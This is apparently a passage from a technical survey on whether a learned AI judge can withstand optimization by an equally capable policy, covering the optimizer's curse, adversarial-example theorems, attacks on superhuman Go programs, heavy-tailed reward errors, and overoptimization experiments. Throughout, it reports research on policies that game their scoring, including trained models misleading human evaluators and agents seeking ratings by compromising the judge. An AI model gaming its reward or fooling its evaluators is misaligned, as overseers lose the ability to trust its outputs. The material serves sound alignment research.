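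Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had left the information out deliberately, since real evaluators often cannot check a long text either. This fairly describes some human evaluation, but the original paper had presented the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the study with people. The trained models did mislead the evaluators, but the critique undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can see the relevant text, would produce such models.

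The human judges also lacked information. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and they had three minutes, so it is hard to tell from their mistakes how well they would have judged the arguments if they had read the whole story.

### What parity has to include

Equal capability helps only if the judge has at least the information the policy used. For the estate, that means the family's circumstances as the user described them, any documents the policy read, and a way to look up the law. The judge also needs enough time to use all this, which the evaluators with three minutes did not have. Finally, it needs some record of how the policy produced the draft, because the text alone may not show whether the policy found a rule or invented it.

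A judge can still miss errors when it has the same information as the policy. Wang's judge saw each mathematics problem in full but accepted many wrong answers. More documents would not have fixed this, because the failure was one of judgment.

Training also gives the policy information that a frozen judge lacks. Each score changes the policy, which gradually learns which kinds of draft score well, while the judge scores every draft with no record of the earlier ones. If a thousand drafts in a row cite obscure inheritance rules, a judge that could compare them might flag the pattern, but each draft looks well sourced when judged alone.

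## The argument that every learned judge can be fooled

Even if developers give the judge all the information the policy has and enough time to use it, the judge is still a neural network that learned from a finite number of examples, so it will overrate some drafts. Researchers call an input adversarial when a learned model errs badly on it and a search can find it. If every judge has such inputs, a strong enough optimizer might fool any judge, however capable.

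### From one error to a failed judge

With B(y) again as the judge's score for a draft y and U(y) as its true value, the judge's error is

e(y) = B(y) − U(y).

The argument's first premise is that e(y) is large and positive for some drafts. Its second is that the optimizer compares every draft it could write and picks the one with the highest score. Together, these supposedly imply that the winning draft's score is high because of the judge's error.

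The first premise is hard to deny because there are so many possible drafts. A draft of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^2,349 forms. If the judge badly overrated only one in a trillion of them, about 10^2,337 drafts would still fool it. Most of these would be gibberish, but a judge trained on ordinary writing has had few examples of gibberish to learn from.

The conclusion also requires that the judge score some bad draft above the best honest one. If the best honest advice about the estate scores 0.95, an error that lifts a bad draft from 0.2 to 0.8 does no harm. But the more drafts the optimizer compares, the more likely it is that the judge overrated the winner, an effect called the optimizer's curse. This happens even if the judge's errors are random and average out to zero.

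### Turner's case against maximizing a judge's score

Alex Turner developed the argument in a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. The results look much the same while she is smarter than he is. But the boy who cares about ratings notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that brings him near the teacher. Once he is far more intelligent, he finds that certain scribbles on a blackboard make his model of her return a rating of ten million. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such scribbles.

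Turner applies this to a judge much like the one in Bostrom's and Christiano's proposals. Enhanced humans spend 5,000 years thinking about a plan and then rate it. Turner argues that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them give it a huge rating. A commenter replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants, and then refuse to look at the plan if he was still unsure it was safe to do so. Turner answered that some plan will fool the judge unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust. A value judge only estimates what such people would conclude, so it adds its own errors to theirs.

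He also considers the parity claim itself, in which the judge and the policy grow more capable together. He argues that judging stops being easier than producing once the producer knows how the judge works and designs plans to compromise it. He is about 95% confident that developers will not train a judge that is secure against an equally capable policy, and about 90% confident even if the judge is reasonably smarter. Both figures are personal estimates, not calculations. He expects a superintelligent policy to exploit even a judge of diamond production or flower planting, so he does not attribute the problem to the complexity of human values.

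One correspondent objected that a judge could give a score of 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else, which would leave nothing to exploit. Turner agreed and limited his claim to judges that have to recognize good plans that people could not have specified themselves. A value judge is one of these, because a developer who could write out the ideal advice would not need the policy.

Turner concludes that developers should not have a system maximize any judge's score without restriction. He applies this to approval-directed agents with many possible actions and to AI systems that aim at the verdict of idealized people. He expects the problem to be mild when there are only a few possible actions.

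Turner's argument is about agents that are trying to get high ratings. He excludes training in which developers only use ratings as rewards, because a reward changes the policy's habits without necessarily making it care about ratings. A policy trained against a value judge might end up trying to give good advice, trying to score well, or doing neither consistently. The argument applies fully only if the policy tries to score well. A policy that isn't trying to score well can still stumble on an answer that the judge overrates, and training then reinforces that answer.

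### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah agreed that a strong search for high ratings selects for the judge's errors, and called this an important argument. But he did not agree that developers should therefore give up on judges, because he thought the alternative, instilling values in the AI, had a similar problem. A mother who tries to teach her son to value hard work might instead teach him to value difficulty for its own sake, so that he takes harder and harder courses and his grades fall. Developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might sometimes reward pictures of diamonds by mistake and teach it to value pictures. With either approach, people convey what is good to the AI through an imperfect process, and strong optimization then magnifies the resulting errors.

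Turner replied that values can be imperfect and still work. If one student cares slightly more about grades and another about learning, both will probably do well at school. A value guides the agent's search for plans, and an agent that wants diamonds doesn't want to trick itself into seeing diamonds that aren't there, whereas an agent that wants a high score gains from any trick that raises it. Shah answered that a wrong value would guide the search just as strongly. An AI that had learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might cover the universe in quartz.

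Another commenter thought that relying on a judge must be worse, because the judge can differ from what people want and the policy can exploit the difference. Shah replied that two small discrepancies may do less harm than one large one. He also denied that a judge must be free of errors, since it may be robust enough that a particular policy cannot exploit the errors it has. The parity claim requires only this robustness, and Turner's argument does not rule it out for a policy of limited ability.

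### Agents that do not search everything

The second premise is that the optimizer compares every possible draft, which no real system does. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans. One commenter imagined an agent that predicts what would happen if it examined every plan and chose the one it rated highest. The agent would foresee choosing a plan that fools its own evaluation, so it would plan in another way.

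Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans does not make an agent safe, because some earlier process selected those plans. Similarly, a trained policy may write only one draft for the user, but training has already scored many thousands. Another commenter observed that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody else had optimized the idea to win the victim over. A value judge is in the victim's position, because every draft it sees comes from a policy that training has optimized to win its approval.

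Training does not search every possibility either. Turner notes that a small model often does better when it learns to imitate a larger model than when it trains directly on the original data, so direct training must have missed better parameters for the small model. Training a policy against a judge could similarly miss the judge's worst errors.

### Errors close to every input

Several mathematical results seem to show that adversarial inputs are unavoidable. The simplest is in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, where Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But the researchers found mistakes by starting from a random point and moving along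 the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small but fixed error rate on this task must have errors close to most points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

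Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 100 gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 10 million raises this only to about 0.23. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a tiny cap of errors around one pole comes near most points.

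Only a classifier that makes no errors at all avoids this problem, and such a classifier is possible here. A simpler network, whose structure suited the task, learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. When trained on only one million, it passed a test on 20 million points, although most of the 500 numbers that defined its boundary were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also found that real images may leave more room for robustness. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone did not explain its weakness.

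*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for a wider range of data. It assumes that each class of inputs spreads out over the space instead of bunching in a small part. If two classes each fill half of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,001 dimensions, then for any classifier, at least 99% of the points in at least one class are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point the classifier labels differently. The paper proves similar theorems for a cube, including one about changing only a few pixels, which is the closest to changing a few words in a draft.

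Several of these assumptions fail for text. Sensible prose makes up a tiny share of all possible strings, and when data are this concentrated the guarantee may become empty. Concentration also mattered in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, where a collection of varied photographs was far easier to attack than handwritten digits with about the same number of dimensions. For low-dimensional image data, they suggest spreading the images out by adding a little random noise to every pixel, but randomly changing every word would ruin a draft.

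The theorem may also guarantee only errors that don't help a policy seeking a high score. It covers a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the space. A sensible judge rejects most possible strings, so for a judge that class would be the acceptable drafts. The theorem would then guarantee that acceptable drafts lie close to drafts the judge rejects.

Shafahi and colleagues also list ways a classifier could resist attack despite their theorems. A classifier that can answer "I don't know" can leave most of the input space unlabeled. An attacker could still push good inputs into the "I don't know" region, but this hardly matters if the judge gives a low score to whatever it cannot assess. Adversarial inputs may also be too hard to compute, even if they exist.

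On the other hand, the theorems concern small changes to an ordinary input, whereas a policy can write any draft. The judge could therefore be safe from every small change and still overrate some entirely different kind of draft.

### How large a robust judge has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs if its output is to change only gradually as its input changes. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A judge with a high constant could give very different scores to nearly identical drafts. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of the order of

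√(nd/p).

A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its output must change steeply in places. To fit the data smoothly, it needs about n × d parameters, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this reading of their result highly speculative. The networks researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion.

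This favors the parity claim a little, since it suggests that small models were fragile partly because they were small. But the law gives only a minimum size, and a model that meets it can still be fragile. The law also assumes that the model's parameters are not extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smoothly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants that divide the minimum by 512, which makes it too loose for working out the size of a safe judge.

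The assumption about noise suits reward models because people disagree when they rate answers. A reward model that reproduces every rater's quirks fits the noise in their ratings, so the law applies to it. Bubeck and Sellke mention that developers might avoid the problem by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. A prompted language model has not been fitted to a set of approval ratings in this way, so the law is less relevant to it.

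### When a score cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares whole policies rather than single inputs. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. If its score counts only the attic and the bedroom, the score is incomplete but unhackable. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the score is hackable.

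Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may choose at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rewards never varies. A judge can fail this strict standard even if it ranks every draft correctly. Suppose three drafts are truly worth 0, 0.6 and 1, and the judge scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle draft has a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.5. A policy that writes the best draft 55% of the time and the worst draft otherwise has a true value and a score of 0.55. The second policy scores higher but is worth less, so the judge is hackable, even though a policy that maximized its score would always write the best draft.

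If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs always exist. A training run passes through only finitely many policies, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular judge belongs to such a pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy is truly worse than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. So this kind of safety is possible in principle, although Skalse and colleagues' standard is almost impossible to meet. However, a policy whose scores rose sharply while the quality of its advice stayed the same would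 not count as reward hacking under the lenient definition.

### Superhuman Go programs

The theorems leave open whether very capable systems are hard to exploit in practice. The board game Go is a good test because programs play it far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program. Researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo by steering games towards positions that KataGo misjudges. The attacker used less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

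FAR.AI chose Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent, whereas a language model is built for many other tasks. KataGo also looks ahead before each move, which should correct some of its network's mistakes. Yet the same attack worked on two other strong programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a Go expert on the team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

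Searching more before each move helped KataGo but did not make it safe. Researchers measure this search in visits, each roughly one step in exploring possible continuations. The attack still won some games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the attacker further. The new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more. It was also less successful than the original attack against an undefended KataGo, so the defense had probably made attacks harder to find. But the defense had not removed the weakness, and researchers also found an attack that used a different strategy.

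These results are strong evidence against the idea that a judge is protected by being more capable overall than its attacker. KataGo loses because it misjudges positions, just as a judge can overrate a draft, and the human who beat it was a much weaker player overall. But the attackers had trained specifically to beat KataGo, and could learn over many games which positions it misjudged. A policy that trains against a frozen judge has a similar opportunity.

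### Size and thinking time

Outside Go, robustness has improved with capability but lagged behind it. FAR.AI notes that by 2023 the best image classifier was right about 91% of ImageNet photographs. The best method with a mathematical guarantee was provably right about only 77.8% of them if an attacker could make tiny changes. With slightly larger changes that people still could not see, this fell to 54.6%, less than an ordinary network had achieved on unaltered photographs in 2012.

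Size does help when developers train for robustness. In one set of experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss, handwritten-digit classifiers trained this way went from about 10% accuracy under attack to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and roughly 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke add that other studies consistently find that larger networks gain more in robustness than in ordinary accuracy.

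FAR.AI cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which language models remained exploitable even after a good deal of training on attacks. Language models are much more general than Go programs or image classifiers, so this result suggests that generality may not be enough to make a judge robust. However, the models in that study were much weaker than today's.

Song and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues tested newer models and found mixed evidence on whether size and longer reasoning improve judging. Neither study used a policy to search for the judge's mistakes, so judges could be less robust than the results suggest. The Go experiments are more informative about thinking time because an attacker was looking for weaknesses.

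Scale might also help if the judge isn't frozen and people keep correcting it. When a policy finds an exploit, people can label the bad output and retrain the judge on it. Robustness then depends on how many corrections the judge needs, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. FAR.AI warns that a policy may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well.

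In March 2023, researchers at FAR.AI gave a subjective estimate of a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. They counted it as solved if attackers could still cause limited losses but not a catastrophe. They also thought that general, human-level systems might turn out to be naturally robust. When they made these estimates, the most capable language models were far weaker than they are now.

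### Whether the optimizer gets there

There is strong evidence that exploitable inputs exist. A judge that scores an enormous number of possible drafts almost certainly overrates some of them badly. Neither greater size nor more thinking has removed such errors from systems that researchers have attacked persistently. The parity claim would be false if it meant that an equally capable judge has no exploitable errors.

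The existence of those errors does not mean that a given optimizer will find them. In the experiment with spheres, 20 million random samples included none of the network's mistakes, while a search guided by the network's internal calculations found them easily. Best-of-n sampling resembles the random test, except that a policy's drafts are not spread evenly over all possible texts. Reinforcement learning is closer to the guided search because each score influences what the policy writes next, but training usually uses only the judge's score, not its internal calculations.

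FAR.AI names three things that make exploitation more likely: an incentive to exploit the judge, the computing power to look for an exploit, and information about how the judge works. Training against a judge's score supplies the incentive, even if the optimizer is a simple training algorithm with no understanding of the judge. Developers partly control the amount of search and the access to the judge. A judge with many exploitable errors could therefore go unexploited in a short training run, while a much better judge might be exploited in a longer one.

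## How the amount of search trades off against the judge's errors

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that one can calculate how much search a judge withstands. Suppose the policy writes three equally good drafts about the estate, each with a true value of 0, and the judge's score for each is off by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores still averages 0.85. With 100 drafts, the highest score averages about 2.5, and with 1,000, about 3.2.

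This is the optimizer's curse, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described for any choice based on estimates of value. The average overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation results in 2007.

Selection can still help despite the curse. If true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. The judge overrates it by a factor of about two, but it is still much better than a random draft. Selection becomes less dependable when the judge makes larger errors on some drafts than others. If its errors are far larger for drafts that cite obscure law, the winner will usually cite obscure law, whether or not such drafts are better.

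### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than a given draft. A random draft's u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n drafts can win and the other n − 1 must score lower. Averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives the formula.

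The formula is exact only if no two drafts ever tie or repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general an upper bound. If no single output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the formula's value. This gap hardly matters for long drafts, where δ is tiny, but it can be large for very short answers. For example, if the policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

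The density nuⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so best-of-n can make a draft at most n times as probable as it was. This limits how quickly a rare exploit can become a likely winner as n grows.

### A flaw in one draft in 1,000

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is an exploit, a bad draft that the judge scores above every honest one. Best-of-n then picks an exploit unless all n drafts are honest, so the probability of picking one is

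1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The table compares this judge with a better one that has a tenth as many such flaws.

| Drafts per question | Exploit wins, 1 in 1,000 | Exploit wins, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The better judge lets developers search ten times as hard at the same risk, but it can still be exploited. Its column reaches the same numbers as the first judge's, one row later. The gain looks even smaller in KL divergence. A policy that writes only exploits is at least 6.9 nats (log 1,000) from the starting policy with the first judge and 9.2 nats (log 10,000) with the second.

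Such flaws barely lower ordinary measures of accuracy. If half of all drafts are good and the judge ranks everything except the exploits perfectly, its AUC is 0.998, yet it usually picks an exploit from n = 1,000 drafts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, cites a similar theoretical result: the accuracy that selection can reach depends on how the judge performs at false-positive rates close to zero, which tests with little search cannot predict.

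The example assumes that the policy stays fixed, that it writes its drafts independently, and that exploits are equally common for every question. If only 1% of questions allow an exploit, and 10% of the drafts on those questions contain one, the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. But exploits can then win on at most 1% of questions, however large n is.

The assumption that exploits outscore every honest draft matters even more. If one draft in 100 is honest and scores above the exploits, an exploit's chance of winning peaks at about 3.5%, near n = 100, and falls below 1 in 10,000 by n = 1,000. More search helps in this case because it finds those high-scoring honest drafts. A judge as capable as the policy might have very few flaws, or might score good drafts above the exploits, but equal capability doesn't guarantee either.

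### When errors have heavy tails

Real errors vary in size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the judge's score as B = U + e, where U is a draft's true value and e is an error independent of U. They ask how E[U | B ≥ t], the average true value of drafts that score at least t, changes as the threshold t rises.

Whether selecting for higher scores keeps improving the true value of drafts depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then under some technical conditions, the average true value of drafts scoring at least t falls back to the average for all drafts as t rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average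 true value of drafts scoring at least t instead grows without bound.

Suppose true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A true value above 10 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²³, while an error above 10 occurs once in 100 drafts. Nearly every draft that scores 10 therefore does so mainly because of error. If the errors also followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 would most likely combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5.

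Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the policy where the judge is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. With the same 1/x² errors, a policy could make errors above 1,000 appear once in 1,000 drafts instead of once in a million. This would raise its average score by about 2 and its KL divergence by about 0.006 nats.

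A value judge that returns a probability between 0 and 1 cannot make errors of this size, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded scores as one way to prevent the effect. But if true value also has an upper limit, the reassuring result for light tails does not apply to this judge either. It can still rank a few exploits at the top, as in the 1-in-1,000 example.

To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme. But the researchers could search only a small part of the space, and scores can look light-tailed even if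 the errors are not.

The assumption that errors are independent of true value is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They describe a judge whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. It scores very good and very bad drafts exactly, but its scores for middling drafts are noisy. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling drafts that the judge overrates, and as the threshold rises, the average true value of the drafts above it falls back to that of a random draft. A value judge could easily err this way if it recognizes excellent and terrible advice but is unsure about the rest. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured against a larger reward model.

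### When more samples make the answer worse

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) worked out when an imperfect judge makes the best number of samples finite. In their model, the policy draws numerical answers from a normal distribution, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to its preferred answer.

Suppose people would on reflection most approve of giving 60% of the estate to the child who did the nursing. The policy's drafts propose shares spread around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge scores 75% highest. A random draft misses the right share by about 14 points (the root mean square error). The highest-scoring of five drafts misses by only about 7, because selection moves the answer from 50% towards 60%. With many more drafts, the highest-scoring one approaches 75% and the error grows to 15 points, slightly worse than choosing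 a draft at random. If the judge instead scored 62% highest, more drafts would keep reducing the error, which would level off at 2 points.

As n grows, the squared error of best-of-n generally approaches the square of the distance between the judge's preferred answer and the right one. If the two answers coincide, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n². Halder and Pehlevan also analyze softer selection, in which a higher score makes a draft more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Light selection helps if better drafts tend to get higher scores. If bad drafts' scores also lie further from the average than good drafts' scores, there can be a finite best number of samples. Neither condition requires a normal distribution.

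A test of the predictions on GSM8K used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the judge, accuracy improved by only about 1% and peaked at a finite number of samples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to check each step of a solution raised accuracy from 77% to 87%, and more samples helped over almost the whole range tested. All three models are similar in size, so training the judge for its task mattered much more than matching the policy's parameter count.

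Even with the good judge, Llama's error fell slowly as the number of samples, n, grew. According to Halder and Pehlevan's conference slides, the error scaled roughly as n to the power −0.187, so ten times as many samples removed only about a third of the remaining errors.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew. When a penalty was subtracted from the scores of unfamiliar-looking responses, accuracy kept improving with larger n. This fix depends on exploits looking unfamiliar, and a fluent paragraph about a nonexistent inheritance rule may look familiar.

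Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true quality may change as the number of drafts, n, grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out more complicated patterns if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises, but they state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the judge puts worthless drafts in the bottom 90% of its ranking, good drafts in the next 9%, exploits in the next 0.9% and excellent drafts in the top 0.1%. The chance that the winning draft is good or excellent rises to 73% at n = 26, falls to 30% at n = 255 and rises again to 99% by n = 5,000.

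Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best n, but it needs a set of outputs with known true quality. Developers of a value judge have no such set, so they would have to guess the best n or estimate it from human ratings that may share the judge's mistakes.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but reinforcement learning makes a rewarded exploit more common, so it is rewarded more often. Best-of-n's limit on how much more probable a draft can become does not apply to reinforcement learning.

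A KL penalty restrains this, but the restraint can give way abruptly. If β is the strength of the penalty, Beirami and colleagues give the policy that best balances score against divergence as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(B(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose every honest draft scores 0.8 and the 1-in-1,000 exploit scores 1. At β = 0.1 the best policy writes exploits 0.7% of the time, at β = 0.05 about 5%, and at β = 0.02 about 96%. With a judge whose exploits are ten times rarer, the last figure drops to 69%, but lowering β to 0.016 brings it back to 96%. The improvement that bought a tenfold increase in search under best-of-n here buys only a slightly weaker penalty.

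Training may stop long before it reaches this optimum, so how quickly an exploit spreads also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as natural selection among drafts. In the simplest version, each update multiplies an exploit's odds by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.1, an exploit grows from one draft in 1,000 to half of all drafts in 73 updates. One that starts ten times rarer takes 97 updates. In the paper's version of GRPO without a KL penalty, rare drafts spread more slowly, and the rarer exploit can take about ten times as long as the more common one. An exploit that the policy has no chance of writing never spreads in either version, although a real network could start to write it after training on other prompts.

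The same model explains why many errors do little damage. Suppose the judge accepts a random 80% of correct answers and a random 30% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues show that the policy improves if the first rate minus the second is positive, and gets worse if it is negative. Here the difference is 0.5, so the policy improves but needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, using randomly corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

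But the judge's errors may not be random. If it always accepts one kind of wrong answer but accepts correct answers only 80% of the time, selection favors that kind of wrong answer, even though the judge is right more often than not. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of rewarded outputs above its starting level, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this includes wrong answers the judge accepts. They also note that nobody has yet extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors a policy can learn to trigger.

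In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic problems with deliberately flawed checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 0.6% when the checker wrongly rewarded answers for containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. When the trigger for the false reward was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that earned the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it.

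Chance also affects whether a policy learns to exploit the judge, because the policy has to write an exploit before training can reinforce it. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained a policy ten times against the same yes-or-no judge on mathematics problems. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer who had seen only one of the other five runs might have concluded that the judge was safe.

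More training does not always lead a model to exploit flaws in its scoring more often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks with tests that passed some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any family, even when two of them were trained for twice as long. The tests still favored correct programs on average, and a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests is of little use on the next task. A value judge's mistaken belief about one country's inheritance law might be similarly hard to exploit widely, but if the judge overrates a confident tone, the policy can use that tone in every draft.

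## Training experiments scored by a stronger reference judge

Calculating how much search a judge withstands requires knowing each draft's true quality. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and human ratings of them are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger AI model in place of human judgment.

### A strong model in place of people

These experiments use a policy, a weaker judge, and a reference judge, which most authors call the "gold" judge. The reference judge scores or compares a large set of outputs, and researchers train the weaker judge to reproduce its verdicts. The policy then optimizes the weaker judge's score. At intervals the reference judge also scores the policy's outputs, but researchers use those scores only to detect overoptimization, not for training.

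The reference judge is usually much larger than the judges that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The design is also suited to testing the parity claim, because researchers can change the size of the learned judge while keeping the standard of quality the same.

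### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Their reference judge had 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons to train judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, with 90,000 comparisons for each judge in the main experiments. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that answered general instructions against each of these judges in turn.

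They measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If R is the gain in the average reference score, the results for best-of-n fit the curve

R = d(α − βd),

and the results for reinforcement learning fit

R = d(α − β log d).

R is measured in standard deviations of the reference score and is zero for the starting policy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate at which quality rises, and β determines how soon the rise slows and reverses. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. They doubt that the reinforcement learning curve holds near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

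One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 samples. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge, although the reference score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole. Even the reference judge scored this worse answer above the correct one, giving it 0.55 compared with 0.48 for the sponge.

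### Where the peak lies

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. If a better judge halves β to 0.125, the peak moves to d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. The gain at the peak only doubles, from 1 to 2. With the first judge, the gain has fallen back to zero by 24 million samples, so the chosen draft is no better than a random one.

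Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The better judge, with β = 0.25, would therefore allow about seven times as much training before quality began to fall.

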